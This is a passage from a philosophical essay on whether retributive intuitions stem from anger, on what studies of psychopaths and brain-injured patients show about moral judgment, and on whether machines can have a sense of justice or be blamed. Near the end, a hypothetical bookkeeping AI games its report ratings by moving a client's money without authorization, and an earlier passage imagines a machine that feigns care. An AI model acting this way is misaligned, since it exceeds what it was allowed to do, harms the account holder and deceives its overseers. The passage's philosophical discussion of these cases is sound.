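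Wiegman's argument is more precise than Greene's, and *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* judges it more viable. The paper applies it to cases where a robot causes harm and neither the robot nor its makers are to blame. People may still want to punish someone, but if Wiegman is right, that desire is not evidence that anyone should suffer.

Faul objects that Wiegman's argument still proves too much. We value our friends for their own sake, but we probably evolved to do so because friends are useful. By the same reasoning, our feelings would be no evidence that friendship is valuable in itself. Faul thinks Wiegman ends up close to the view that everything is valuable only as a means to something else, which can't be right, because there would then be no final end for anything to be a means to.

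Wiegman answers that his argument applies only to the value of actions, and that biological goods such as survival might be part of what makes a life go well. But his argument still seems to undermine the belief that pain is bad in itself. Pain feels bad apart from its effects but evolved to feel that way because of them, which looks very like the mismatch he finds in anger.

A consequentialist could say instead that we have better evidence about pain. A woman with toothache seems to feel the badness of her pain directly, so she does not need to trust an evolved reaction to some distant fact. Nobody experiences the goodness of the carer's suffering in this way, and the carer herself would feel only that it was awful. This seems the most promising way to treat the two beliefs differently, though a sceptic will say that the woman knows directly how strongly she wants the pain to stop, not that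 it is bad.

### Nichols and norms without foundations

In "Brute Retributivism" (2013), Shaun Nichols accepts that retribution has emotional roots but does not think this is a reason to give it up. In his view, people accept that wrongdoers should be punished without inferring it from anything more basic, and anger helps explain why they hold this norm so strongly. But the norm against hurting innocent people seems much the same. It owes a good deal to our distress at seeing others in pain, and we don't suspend it while we look for a deeper justification.

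Nichols's comparison is especially awkward for anyone who doubts that there are moral facts independent of human attitudes. If there are no such facts about desert, we can't fault anger for failing to track them. We then have to decide which of our norms we want to keep, and we can't settle that by explaining how they evolved.

Some norms that people accept without argument are terrible. A man may feel, with great anger and no further reason, that he must kill a sister who married against her family's wishes. Nichols can say that other norms count against this one, including the man's own belief that it is wrong to kill people who have harmed nobody. But the norm against causing suffering also counts against punishing the carer. Unlike the norm against hurting innocent people, retribution requires us to hurt someone, so it seems reasonable to ask for more support before we act on it. Gregg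 Caruso similarly argues that people who want to inflict harm have the burden of justifying it.

This suggests a stronger version of the debunking argument than Greene's. It would use Wiegman's narrower target, and its conclusion would be only that, if anger explains why the carer's suffering seems good in itself, this appearance is too weak a reason to imprison her. It would not require proof that retributivism is false or that consequentialism is true. Faul's friendship example would also be a weaker objection to this version, because a man who wrongly believes that his friends matter for their own sake does not imprison anyone because of that belief.

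The argument would still need three things. First, anger would have to explain the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and not just how much people punish or how strongly they feel. The experiments have not established this, and studying people who feel little emotion would test it better than studying angrier students. Second, its defenders would need a reason to trust the belief that suffering is bad, and that reason could not be open to the same objection. Without that belief, nobody would have to justify causing suffering. Third, there would have to be no good argument for desert that does without the intuition. A retributivist who could repair Morris's argument about fairness, or Hampton's about the victim's worth, could admit that he was furious with the carer, because his argument would not depend on his anger.

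## Can people with blunted emotions tell right from wrong?

Psychologists cannot switch off people's emotions for an experiment, but they have studied people who feel much less guilt, pity or distress than others by asking them about right and wrong. If moral judgements come from such feelings, these people should judge differently.

Psychopaths are the best-known examples of people with blunted emotions. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* quotes a summary of the classic description, which includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poverty of emotion and a lack of guilt. Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy with a 20-item checklist that Robert Hare published in 1991, and the threshold for diagnosis is a score of 30. The checklist covers impulsiveness and criminal history as well as feelings, so two people can get the same score for different reasons.

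### Is it wrong if the teacher allows it?

Nichols's example of hitting and pyjamas comes from research using the moral/conventional task. In this task, the experimenter describes misdeeds, such as pulling someone's hair or talking in class, and asks whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it.

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. The other offenders distinguished the two kinds of misdeed, but the psychopaths did not. When Blair asked why an act was wrong, the psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's pain. He thought a lack of empathy explained both results. Children who hit another child are usually upset to see the child cry, so they come to feel that hitting is bad whatever the teacher says. A child who isn't upset by the crying learns that hitting is bad only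 from being told.

If this is right, psychopaths should think that hitting is fine when the teacher allows it. But according to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths in Blair's study tended to say that even with permission, acts like talking in class would be wrong. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how much they had improved. That is plausible, since a man hoping for release has good reason to condemn everything on the list. But if he was exaggerating on purpose, we can't tell from his answers whether he knew the difference between hitting and talking in class.

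In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and half broke only a convention, then asked them to sort the acts, so prisoners could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, though intelligence did. However, prisoners with high scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist, which includes traits such as shallow feelings and lack of remorse, did worse. Blair's theory is about those emotional traits, so the study undermines his result more than his theory.

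The hint may also have helped prisoners who saw nothing wrong with hitting people. They may have known which acts other people consider seriously wrong without agreeing with them. In the same way, an atheist who went to a Catholic school could sort sixteen sins into mortal and venial ones, especially if a priest told him there were eight of each.

### Knowing and not caring

Trolley cases avoid part of this problem, because there is no standard answer to learn. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch clinic, and to 35 healthy men. All three groups approved of acts like turning the switch more often than acts like pushing the stranger off the footbridge, and their answers did not differ significantly. A stressful test raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the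 other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that the psychopaths reacted less to stress.

Fourteen psychopaths are too few to support the claim in the paper's title. In four of the eleven dilemmas where harming someone would help other people, they approved of the harm 20 to 40 per cent more often than the other groups, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference. It is also unclear how psychopathic these men were. Cima and colleagues used a cut-off of 26 rather than 30, and they report an average score of 27 with a standard deviation of 8.6. The standard deviation could not be that large if everyone in the group scored at least 26.

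The men also answered the question "Would you do it?", which is different from whether it would be right. If psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, they should differ from other people on the first question but not the second. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports this pattern, so it supports the idea of knowing without caring better than the Dutch study does.

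A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found that people with higher psychopathy scores judged and reasoned about moral questions somewhat differently, but the average correlations were only between 0.1 and 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 would mean that psychopathy accounted for just 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers, far less than we would expect if it left people unable to tell right from wrong.

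An average may hide larger differences, though. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, the four parts of the psychopathy checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, so they may partly cancel out in a total score. Psychopaths may also differ most on questions that researchers seldom ask. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening others, but hardly affected their judgements about injuring them. A possible reason is that people are taught as children that injuring others is wrong, whereas it is easier to see why you shouldn't tell a man that you know where his daughter goes to school if you realise how frightened he will be.

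Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic prisoners with 25 other prisoners. The psychopaths were more lenient about accidental harm but judged deliberate harm much as the others did. Young and colleagues attribute this to a failure to appreciate what the victim went through. They may be right, but the psychopaths' judgments were not obviously worse, since they were closer to the principle, which Adam Smith thought everybody accepts, that people are to blame only for what they intend.

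### Smothering the baby

Adults who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the middle, often lose much of their guilt, embarrassment and compassion but remain as intelligent as before. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six such patients in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. A psychologist, relying partly on their families' accounts, rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

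The patients answered 50 questions, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with injuries elsewhere in the brain. On questions with no moral content and on dilemmas like the switch, the patients answered much like everyone else. They also rejected every plainly selfish act, such as abandoning a baby to avoid having to look after it. They differed on 13 harder cases, such as smothering a baby to save several other people. The odds that a patient would approve of the act were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If a healthy person approved a third of the time, a patient would approve about 70 per cent of the time.

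This is better evidence for Greene's theory than his brain scans, because these patients had lost the emotion before anyone asked for their moral judgments. Six patients is a small sample, but *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes later studies with similar results. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, approved of sacrificing someone less often than healthy people did. Their skin responses also showed more emotional arousal.

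Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial patients relied on rules they still knew, such as saving as many people as possible and not hurting anyone. When the rules agreed, the patients answered normally. When the rules conflicted, they tended to favour saving more people, which a consequentialist might see as a sign that the injury had improved their judgement. Knowing the rules doesn't explain this preference. Cima and colleagues offer a possible explanation, that emotion affects how bad an act seems rather than whether it seems bad. A patient may still think it is bad to smother the baby, but not bad enough to let everyone die.

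### Turning down two euros

Because these patients seem calm, they might help test whether anger makes people punish. Researchers have had them play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split, say, ten dollars and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject an offer of two dollars, apparently giving up money to punish unfairness. A person without emotions would presumably take the two dollars.

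But Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, found that seven ventromedial patients rejected offers of one, two or three dollars more often than other people. They concluded that the patients had trouble controlling their emotions. On this view, the injury leaves people with little feeling for others but quick to anger when frustrated. *The role of social cognition in decision making* says that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both this result and the one about moral dilemmas. It points out that the players were playing for real money, whereas the dilemmas were imaginary.

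In *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino suggest that the patients rejected low offers because they cared less about money they would only get later, not because they were unusually angry. Their seven patients also rejected more low offers than other people did when the offer was just a number on a screen, but the difference disappeared when each offer came with an envelope containing the cash. The patients said they were about as angry at low offers as everyone else, and the five whose skin responses were measured reacted less to unfairness than healthy people did.

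The patients also rejected low offers from a computer about as often as offers from a person, even though they knew the computer chose at random. Healthy people were more willing to accept a low offer from the computer. Because the patients treated random offers much like a person's, their refusals are hard to see as punishment. Moretti and colleagues think the patients may have fallen back on a habit of accepting fair offers and refusing unfair ones.

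So these patients don't show that people punish without anger, because they reported normal anger and may not have been punishing anyone. They seem to have lost guilt more than anger. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage* reports that six ventromedial patients gave less to other players and were less trustworthy than healthy people, although they had normal expectations of how others would behave. They could tell what was fair, but being unfair themselves bothered them less.

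### Autism and the concern for reasons

In 2002 the Australian philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that people can be conscientious without much empathy, using autistic people as her example. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling or to imagine being in their place. Yet many are scrupulous about honesty and fairness, and take the trouble to work out, by asking and reasoning, what other people can see at a glance. If moral concern came from empathy, we might expect them to be as indifferent to others as psychopaths are. Kennett concludes that moral agency depends, much as Kant thought, on a concern to act for good reasons, and that psychopaths lack this concern as well as empathy.

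Suppose an autistic man teases a colleague about his stammer and doesn't notice that the colleague is hurt. When somebody tells him, he is appalled, apologises and never does it again. Kennett can say he stopped because he saw a reason to, while a follower of Hume can say he stopped because he felt sorry for his colleague once he knew.

Psychologists often distinguish between working out what someone feels and being moved by it. Blair found that autistic children could do the moral/conventional task, and he thinks autism mainly impairs the first ability and psychopathy the second. If he is right, autistic people may have plenty of the sympathy that matters to Hume. Some researchers add that autistic people's difficulty with empathy comes from alexithymia, or trouble identifying one's own feelings, which is common among them but far from universal. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian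 moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links alexithymia to lower concern for victims and greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save several.

Victoria McGeer raised a different objection, that a concern for reasons may itself be emotional. Some autistic people describe a passionate need for order and great distress when others break rules, and she thinks their moral concern may grow out of this. Kennett could reply that Kant also thought reverence for the moral law was a feeling, but one that reason produces. It is hard to test whether the feeling or the reasoning comes first. Kennett seems right that moral concern need not start with imagining someone else's pain. But the man who teased his colleague was appalled, so he is not an example of someone moved by reasons alone.

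### Must a moral judgement move you?

Suppose the carer had said, as she emptied the old man's account, that it was wrong to rob him. She seemed to mean it, but she felt no reluctance then and no regret later. Philosophers called internalists would deny that she really judged it wrong, because they think that making such a judgement involves being moved by it at least a little. Externalists think she may have believed it and simply not cared. (If she had been reluctant but wanted the money more, both sides could agree that she judged it wrong.)

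The Australian philosopher Michael Smith defended a form of internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He pointed out that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation usually changes too. Externalists can explain this by saying that good people want to do whatever is right. Smith objects that good people would then care about the wrong thing. A good woman who visits her sick friend wants her friend to feel better, and we would think less of her if she wanted only to do the right thing.

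Psychopaths are the obvious counterexample to internalism. One reply, which goes back to the British philosopher R. M. Hare, is that a psychopath who calls theft wrong only means that other people call it wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate people's own moral judgments from their beliefs about society's by asking some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. Its results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. So some psychopaths may well be reporting a standard that isn't theirs, though the participants were online workers, not prisoners.

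Hare's reply is less convincing for brain-injured patients. The American philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that people with ventromedial damage understood moral words before their injury and still use them in the same way, but no longer seem moved by their moral judgements. It would be odd to say they had forgotten what "wrong" means. Kennett and Cordelia Fine answered that what these patients say about imaginary cases may not show what they think when they are about to act. A patient might agree in a clinic that cheating a friend is wrong, but never think "I mustn't do this" while he is cheating one.

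A severely depressed woman may know that she ought to ring her mother and feel no inclination to do it. Smith allows for cases like hers by claiming only that people are moved by their moral judgements if they are rational, and he says depression can interfere with that. His view seems more plausible than the claim that an unmoved person can't be making a moral judgement, but it implies that somebody can sincerely judge an act wrong and be wholly unmoved. When Nichols asked students about a psychopath who said he knew hurting people was wrong but didn't care, most thought he really understood that it was wrong.

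None of this shows that a whole community could judge acts wrong without ever feeling anything about them. If its members had a word they applied to theft and cruelty but had never minded either, it is hard to see why we should translate that word as "wrong" rather than "against the rules" or "harmful".

### What these people still feel

These cases are an imperfect guide to how a being without feelings would judge, because these people still have feelings. Psychopaths have desires and often lose their tempers. The brain-injured patients were in normal moods, and autistic people may feel a great deal. So the studies mostly show what happens when people have less guilt or pity. Greene thinks anger explains the belief in retribution, and none of these groups lacks anger. The tests also didn't cover whether a wrongdoer should suffer even if it would do no good.

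These people also learned about right and wrong from others with ordinary emotions. The patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues were injured as adults, after years of feeling guilt and pity. In 1999 Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the same part of the brain before they were sixteen months old. Both grew up in stable homes, but they lied and stole without remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned badly about moral problems, thinking mainly about how to avoid punishment. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that people may need emotions more for learning to make moral judgements than for making them later.

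Many psychopaths presumably felt little guilt or pity even as children. But their parents and teachers were horrified by some acts and merely annoyed by others, and a child can learn from these reactions which acts are seriously wrong. A child who learns this way depends on other people's emotions, just as a colour-blind child depends on other people's colour vision to learn that ripe tomatoes are red.

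## Must an agent feel anything to have a sense of justice?

A machine that learns about right and wrong from human writing is in much the same position as the colour-blind child. It has never been robbed and may not mind if it is, but it could learn to condemn the carer from the many descriptions of people who deeply resented being robbed. Philosophers disagree about whether it would then have a sense of justice itself or only know a lot about the human one.

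*Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) describes four kinds of ethical agent distinguished by the philosopher James Moor. An ethical impact agent is anything that has good or bad effects, such as a watch that reminds its owner of appointments. An implicit ethical agent has a moral requirement built into its design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can recognise morally relevant facts and use them to make decisions. Misselhorn mentions attempts to give a robot vacuum cleaner a module that takes account of animals' lives, so that it might steer round a ladybird. A full ethical agent is also conscious and has free will. The main dispute is over whether a machine could be an explicit ethical agent, and a good one, without feeling anything.

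### Trust and affection

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes how a sense of justice might grow in a society whose institutions are already just. A small child comes to love his parents because they plainly love him. When he disobeys them, he shares their disapproval and feels guilty. If he never felt guilty, we would doubt that he loved or trusted them. Later he joins a school, a team and a workplace, where other people do their share and clearly mean to. He grows fond of them and feels guilty when he lets them down. Finally he sees that he and the people he cares about benefit from just institutions, and he comes to want to act on the principles of justice themselves, even towards strangers.

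Part of growing up is learning to see things from other people's positions, but Rawls points out that a swindler needs the same skill. So on his account, having a sense of justice means being moved by justice. He thinks someone who acted justly only when it benefited them would have no real friends and could not feel resentment or indignation. If one such egoist cheats another, the victim may be furious but has no grounds for complaint, because he doesn't accept any principle that the cheat has broken. Rawls had already said in 1963 that people like this would lack "certain essential elements of humanity".

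Rawls's stages describe how human beings grow up, so a machine incapable of affection might still acquire a sense of justice another way. Rawls says that people accept moral principles for various reasons, and that accepting them is normally enough to produce the moral feelings. He leaves open how much adults still need affection to stay just, though he would be surprised if they needed none.

Rawls also denies that moral feelings are particular sensations. A man's discomfort is guilt rather than fear because he would explain it by saying that he wronged somebody, and because he is inclined to apologise and make amends. A machine could give that explanation, apologise and make amends. If it did so reliably, it would have much of what Rawls means by guilt, whether or not it had any sensations.

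But a machine could also produce all this without caring about justice. Rawls admits that real and apparent friendship may look alike for a while, but thinks we can usually tell them apart in the long run. This is true of people, partly because pretending is tiring and sooner or later the pretender has something to gain by stopping. A machine trained to act as though it cared might never get tired. We would need to know what produced its behaviour, and we might not learn that by watching it for longer.

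Rawls thinks the capacity for a sense of justice also bears on who is owed justice. He writes that "those who can give justice are owed justice." In his view, a being qualifies if it can have a conception of its own good and a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. Babies qualify because they will ordinarily develop both. Having more than the minimum capacity brings no extra rights, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it.

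If a machine had a sense of justice, we might owe it justice, but only if it also had a good of its own. A system that wanted nothing for itself could divide an estate fairly between heirs, but nothing would count as treating it fairly in return. Rawls doesn't claim that a creature must have the capacity for a sense of justice to have claims of justice, though he thinks we are not required to give strict justice to creatures without it. We should still not be cruel to them, because they can suffer. A machine that felt pain but had no sense of justice would be in the same position as an animal, so the capacity to feel could give a machine different claims on us than the capacity to judge.

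### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a human being but has no conscious experience. It complains about the cold without feeling cold. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It might give to charity or betray its friends, but it would never feel sympathy or remorse. She thinks algorithms resemble zombies in some of what they do, since they help decide who gets a job and who goes to jail.

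Véliz's argument is about judging for the right reasons. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has no idea what pain is. She thinks an agent must have felt some pain, though not every kind, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. For a machine that feels nothing, she says, values are only items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. She concludes that no machine could be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense without being a full one.

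Véliz also says that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that it can't question the goal its makers gave it. In 2021 this was a fair description of a program that sorts job applications. But a current language model may change its answer when given a better argument, and may refuse a task because it would harm someone. Véliz can reply that the model still only does what its training makes it do. That may be so, but people's upbringing also shapes what persuades them, so her case now depends almost entirely on her point about feeling.

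Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that feeling is necessary. A man who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that somebody is one. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but we can see why it would be wrong to torture one. A woman who has only been mildly sad should not claim to know how a severely depressed friend feels. Semler thinks we mainly need to know that someone is suffering and how badly, and a being could find this out without having suffered.

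Véliz can reply that all these people have felt some kind of pain and are extrapolating from it. Semler admits that no known being understands morality without ever having felt anything. But she thinks her opponents must explain why a little experience of pain should make so much difference to someone's understanding of wrongs quite unlike it.

One possible explanation is that an unfeeling machine would have to take our word that any kind of suffering is bad. Suppose explorers meet aliens who do everything they can to avoid a state they call zarg, which isn't painful, frightening, dull or like anything a human being has ever disliked. The explorers would be right not to cause zarg, but they would be taking the aliens' word that it was bad. The machine could still know that suffering was bad and act accordingly, as the colour-blind child knows which tomatoes to pick, but there seems to be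 something about cruelty it would not understand.

Injustice is less clearly a matter of suffering, though. The old man may have died without finding out about the theft, so it may never have hurt him. To see what was wrong with it, a judge has to understand that the money was his, that he depended on the carer and that she knew he trusted her. It is hard to see how having had toothache would help. Véliz could say that property and trust matter only because people's lives can go well or badly for them, and that nobody could grasp this without having a life that went well or badly. That is possible, but it connects justice to the experience of pain less directly, which makes the argument weaker.

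### Acting for the right reasons

Even a machine that understood the theft and refused to help with it might not be refusing for the right reasons. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a similar objection to autonomous weapons. They imagine a soldier who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's race and wants to kill them. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but most of us would much rather send somebody else. They also imagine a soldier who simply doesn't care about the people he kills. They think a weapon that always chose the right target would be like this second soldier, because it couldn't act for moral reasons.

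Our unease about the indifferent soldier may come from a suspicion that he will behave badly one day. If we were certain that he never would, and that the caring soldier sometimes would, many people would send the indifferent one. But they might still think he lacked something, which is enough to support the objection if the question is whether he has a sense of justice.

Semler replies that a machine without feelings could act for moral reasons. On a common view that goes back to Hume, someone acts for a reason when a belief and a desire lead her to act. Beliefs don't seem to need feelings, because believing that Switzerland is a country usually doesn't feel like anything. Many desires don't need them either. A teacher may want a marker and reach for it without feeling any longing. So if a robot believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right and therefore helped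 him, it would be acting for a moral reason.

But the teacher wants the marker because she wants her students to learn. If she found out that none of them had learned anything all year and she didn't mind, we would begin to doubt that she had ever wanted to teach them. Perhaps an agent can have a desire without feeling anything at a particular moment, but not without any tendency to be pleased or disappointed. A robot that helped strangers but could never be sorry when its help failed would then have something less than a desire to help. Semler could say that the robot's disappointment might consist in trying again and revising its plans, but this is a claim about what disappointment is.

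Purves and his colleagues also argue that nobody could write morality down as a set of rules, so nobody could program a machine to follow it. Véliz similarly points out that a robot instructed never to make people cry would never vaccinate a child. This is a good objection to machines that work from written rules. But as Formosa and Ryan point out in *Making Moral Machines*, nobody can write down rules for playing Go brilliantly either, and machines have learned to do it. Whether they can learn justice the same way is an open question, and it is more about learning than about feeling.

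Followers of Kant have a different reason for thinking that a machine could do without feelings. They judge an agent by whether it grasps a principle and acts on it because it is right. They might let a machine test its principles by asking whether everybody could act on them. Suppose the carer is crying as she tells the system that keeps the old man's books to hide her withdrawals. The system considers the principle of falsifying accounts whenever somebody with a password asks. If every bookkeeper did this, nobody would trust accounts, and falsifying them would be pointless. So the system refuses, although a kind person might have given way because she was crying.

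But Misselhorn says that machines can't strictly be moral agents in Kant's sense, because they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. The lack of inclinations doesn't seem decisive, since Kant himself thought that God's will is perfectly good without ever being tempted. The lack of a will is a more serious problem. If the system runs the test only because an engineer installed it, and would approve of theft if she had installed a different one, the principle seems to be hers. A Kantian could answer that parents give their children principles too. But grown children can examine those principles and reject some of them, so the Kantian would have to require that the machine be able to do the same. That requirement doesn't mention feeling, and a machine that met it would share more of our sense of justice than one that merely copied our verdicts.

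### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a much lower standard in 2004. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so, for example by learning. If it can also cause moral good or evil, they call it a moral agent, even if it has no feelings or mind. They count a rescue dog that finds a buried child as a moral agent, though the Earl of Shaftesbury would have said that no dog could be virtuous.

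Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help. This isn't quite fair, because tornadoes don't learn from experience. Her other objection is better. She thinks that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can praise or blame it, and Floridi and Sanders deny this of their mindless agents. They say that a machine can be accountable, meaning that it was the source of the harm, without being responsible.

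Floridi and Sanders could reply that the distinction is useful. If a trading program is ruining pensioners, we can identify it as the source and correct, disconnect or delete it without first settling whether it has a mind. This is sensible advice, but it applies equally to a program with no notion of fairness. Formosa and Ryan imagine a self-driving car that counts the people in each lane before an unavoidable crash and swerves towards the smaller number. It may sometimes make the choice a thoughtful person would, but it would still only count people if the larger group had just pushed someone into the road. Floridi and Sanders show that a machine can do good or evil without feelings, which few people would dispute, so we learn little from their view about what a sense of justice requires.

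### Could the right organisation be an emotion?

Functionalists would reject the assumption, made throughout this dispute, that a machine has no emotions. They think a state counts as anger because of its causes and effects, such as what sets it off, how it directs attention and what calms it down. On this view, a machine would be indignant if it had a state that was set off by injustice, made it drop other plans, pushed it to protest and subsided when the wrongdoer apologised. Semler thinks a machine could have a sense of right and wrong without feelings, whereas a functionalist can agree with Véliz that feelings are necessary and say that a machine could have them.

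The American philosopher Ned Block gave a reason for doubt in 1978. He imagined giving everyone in China a radio and having each person do the job of a single brain cell, so that for an hour the whole country was organised like somebody's brain. If the brain was an angry one, it would follow that China itself had become angry, apart from any anger in the people holding the radios, which most people find absurd.

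David Chalmers, who made zombies famous, still thinks a system organised in the right way would have feelings. He asks us to imagine replacing a man's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work. The man goes on saying he is furious about the theft, because his brain still works the same way. If he no longer feels that anger by the end, it either vanished when a surgeon put in one particular chip or faded slowly while he sincerely insisted it was as strong as ever, and Chalmers finds both hard to believe.

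I find this persuasive for a machine that copies a brain in fine detail, but it doesn't support the claim that a program is indignant because it writes as an indignant person would, since the program might work quite differently inside. Véliz adds that feeling may depend on having a living body, with a heart that beats faster and skin that sweats. A functionalist can count bodily signals as part of the organisation, but then a machine without anything like them would lack that part.

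The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks we may not need to know whether robots feel anything in order to live with them. In his 2010 article "Moral Appearances", he accepts that robots lack feelings, and that robots which merely followed rules would be rather like psychopaths. But he suggests that robots might learn to appear to have emotions, and that this is less of a fraud than it sounds, because human morality also depends on appearances. When a colleague apologises, we go by her face, her voice and what she does next, without inspecting her mind.

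One objection is that we care about the appearance because we take it as a sign of something else. If we discovered that the colleague had practised her apology in front of a mirror and laughed about it afterwards, we would take back our forgiveness. Coeckelbergh can reply, rightly, that such discoveries are rare and that daily life would be impossible if we waited for proof of sincerity. But we trust a stranger's apology partly because most people who look sorry are sorry. We have no such record with machines, and companies have a strong incentive to sell ones that look as sorry as possible. On his view, a robot could be accepted among us as if it had a sense of justice, which is the kind of sharing that depends most on us rather than on the robot.

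### Could a machine answer for a wrong?

Suppose the carer was honest and the bookkeeping system itself moved 20,000 pounds out of the old man's account. The system also managed a business, and it had learned that its reports got better ratings when that business looked healthy. Nobody told it to steal or foresaw that it would. The daughter now wants somebody to answer for it.

The system could partly answer for moving the money. It might explain why it did so, admit that this was wrong, pay the money back and stop doing such things. Semler imagines a zombie that does all this, and sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible just because it doesn't know how being wronged feels. But she accepts that theories like Strawson's, which tie responsibility to emotions, may not count the zombie as responsible.

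Punishment is harder to apply to a machine. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because nobody can punish a thing that feels nothing and values nothing. If she is right, and an unfeeling machine could be responsible for a wrong, retributivists would have to say that it deserves hard treatment it could never receive. They could avoid this by saying that only beings that can suffer can deserve punishment. They could also count the loss of anything the machine aims at as hard treatment, though deleting a program's goals would then look a lot like punishing it. Philosophers who think blame consists in withdrawing trust can more easily explain how to blame a machine, since the daughter can stop trusting the system with money.

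Véliz also worries that if we blame machines, the people who design and sell them will escape blame. This is a real danger, but it doesn't show that a machine must feel to be a moral agent. If two men rob a bank together, blaming one doesn't make the other less blameworthy. And a company could shift blame onto a machine that had feelings, as companies now do with junior employees.

Barrow (2022), in *Moral Zombies*, a commentary on Véliz's article, objects that nobody can check from outside whether a machine is sentient, which makes sentience an awkward basis for liability. Véliz says that we can't prove that rocks aren't sentient either, and leaves the burden of proof with anyone who thinks that algorithms are. Barrow answers that being wrong about algorithms matters much more, because rocks don't do anything by themselves. Courts needn't settle the question to assign liability, just as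 they can make a dog's owner pay for its bites without deciding what the dog understood.

### The retribution gap

Making somebody pay is not the same as finding somebody to blame. In 2016 the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued that robots could leave people wanting to punish and unable to find anyone who deserves it. His argument goes roughly like this:

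1. When an agent causes serious harm, people want to punish it, or someone responsible for it, because they think the culprit deserves to suffer.
2. As robots act more and more without human control, they will cause more of this harm.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or the people who made them.
4. But neither will be fitting targets.
5. People will therefore want retribution and have nobody to direct it at.

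Danaher distinguishes this from the better-known problem of compensation. A victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and a machine that learns may do things nobody could have foreseen. But the law can deal with this by making companies pay whether or not they were at fault, or by setting up an insurance fund. Neither would satisfy someone who wants a guilty person punished, because neither condemns anybody.

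The first premise is partly a claim about psychology, and Danaher relies on research by Carlsmith and others to say that people are naturally retributive. Later evidence is more mixed. But his argument requires only that the desire for retribution be common and fairly strong, and there is decent evidence that it is.

The fourth premise is more open to question. Danaher thinks that people deserve retributive blame only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. A firm that sold the bookkeeping system after seeing it steal in trials would easily meet this standard. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The woman in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. At least in that case the law found someone to punish, whether or not she most deserved it.

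A responsibility gap also requires a robot that is only partly independent. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a strongly autonomous robot, which would act for its own reasons and in light of its own experience. We might be able to blame a robot like that, and if a robot is only a complicated tool, we can blame whoever used it carelessly. The gap arises with robots in between, which their makers no longer control but which can't yet answer for their actions. Young children and dogs are also in this position. When a dog with no history of biting attacks someone, the owner may owe the victim money without being morally to blame. Most victims come to accept this, but people may find it harder to accept when a robot loses their savings.

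Danaher doesn't object to robots or claim that somebody must fill the gap. If nobody deserves to be punished for the missing money, then justice doesn't require a punishment, however much the daughter wants one. But the desire to punish affects what people do even if, as *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* argues, we have no good reason to trust it. After Herzberg's death, people in a city near Phoenix reportedly threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Danaher also worries that people who can't find a guilty person will settle for punishing an innocent one, such as a junior engineer whose name is on the code.

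### Punishing machines anyway

In a pilot study for Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, people judged that machines could do wrong and punished them for it. In the next study, people who punished a machine felt less satisfied that justice had been done than people who punished a human being. Two further studies reproduced some of these findings but not all of them, so the difference may be real but not very dependable.

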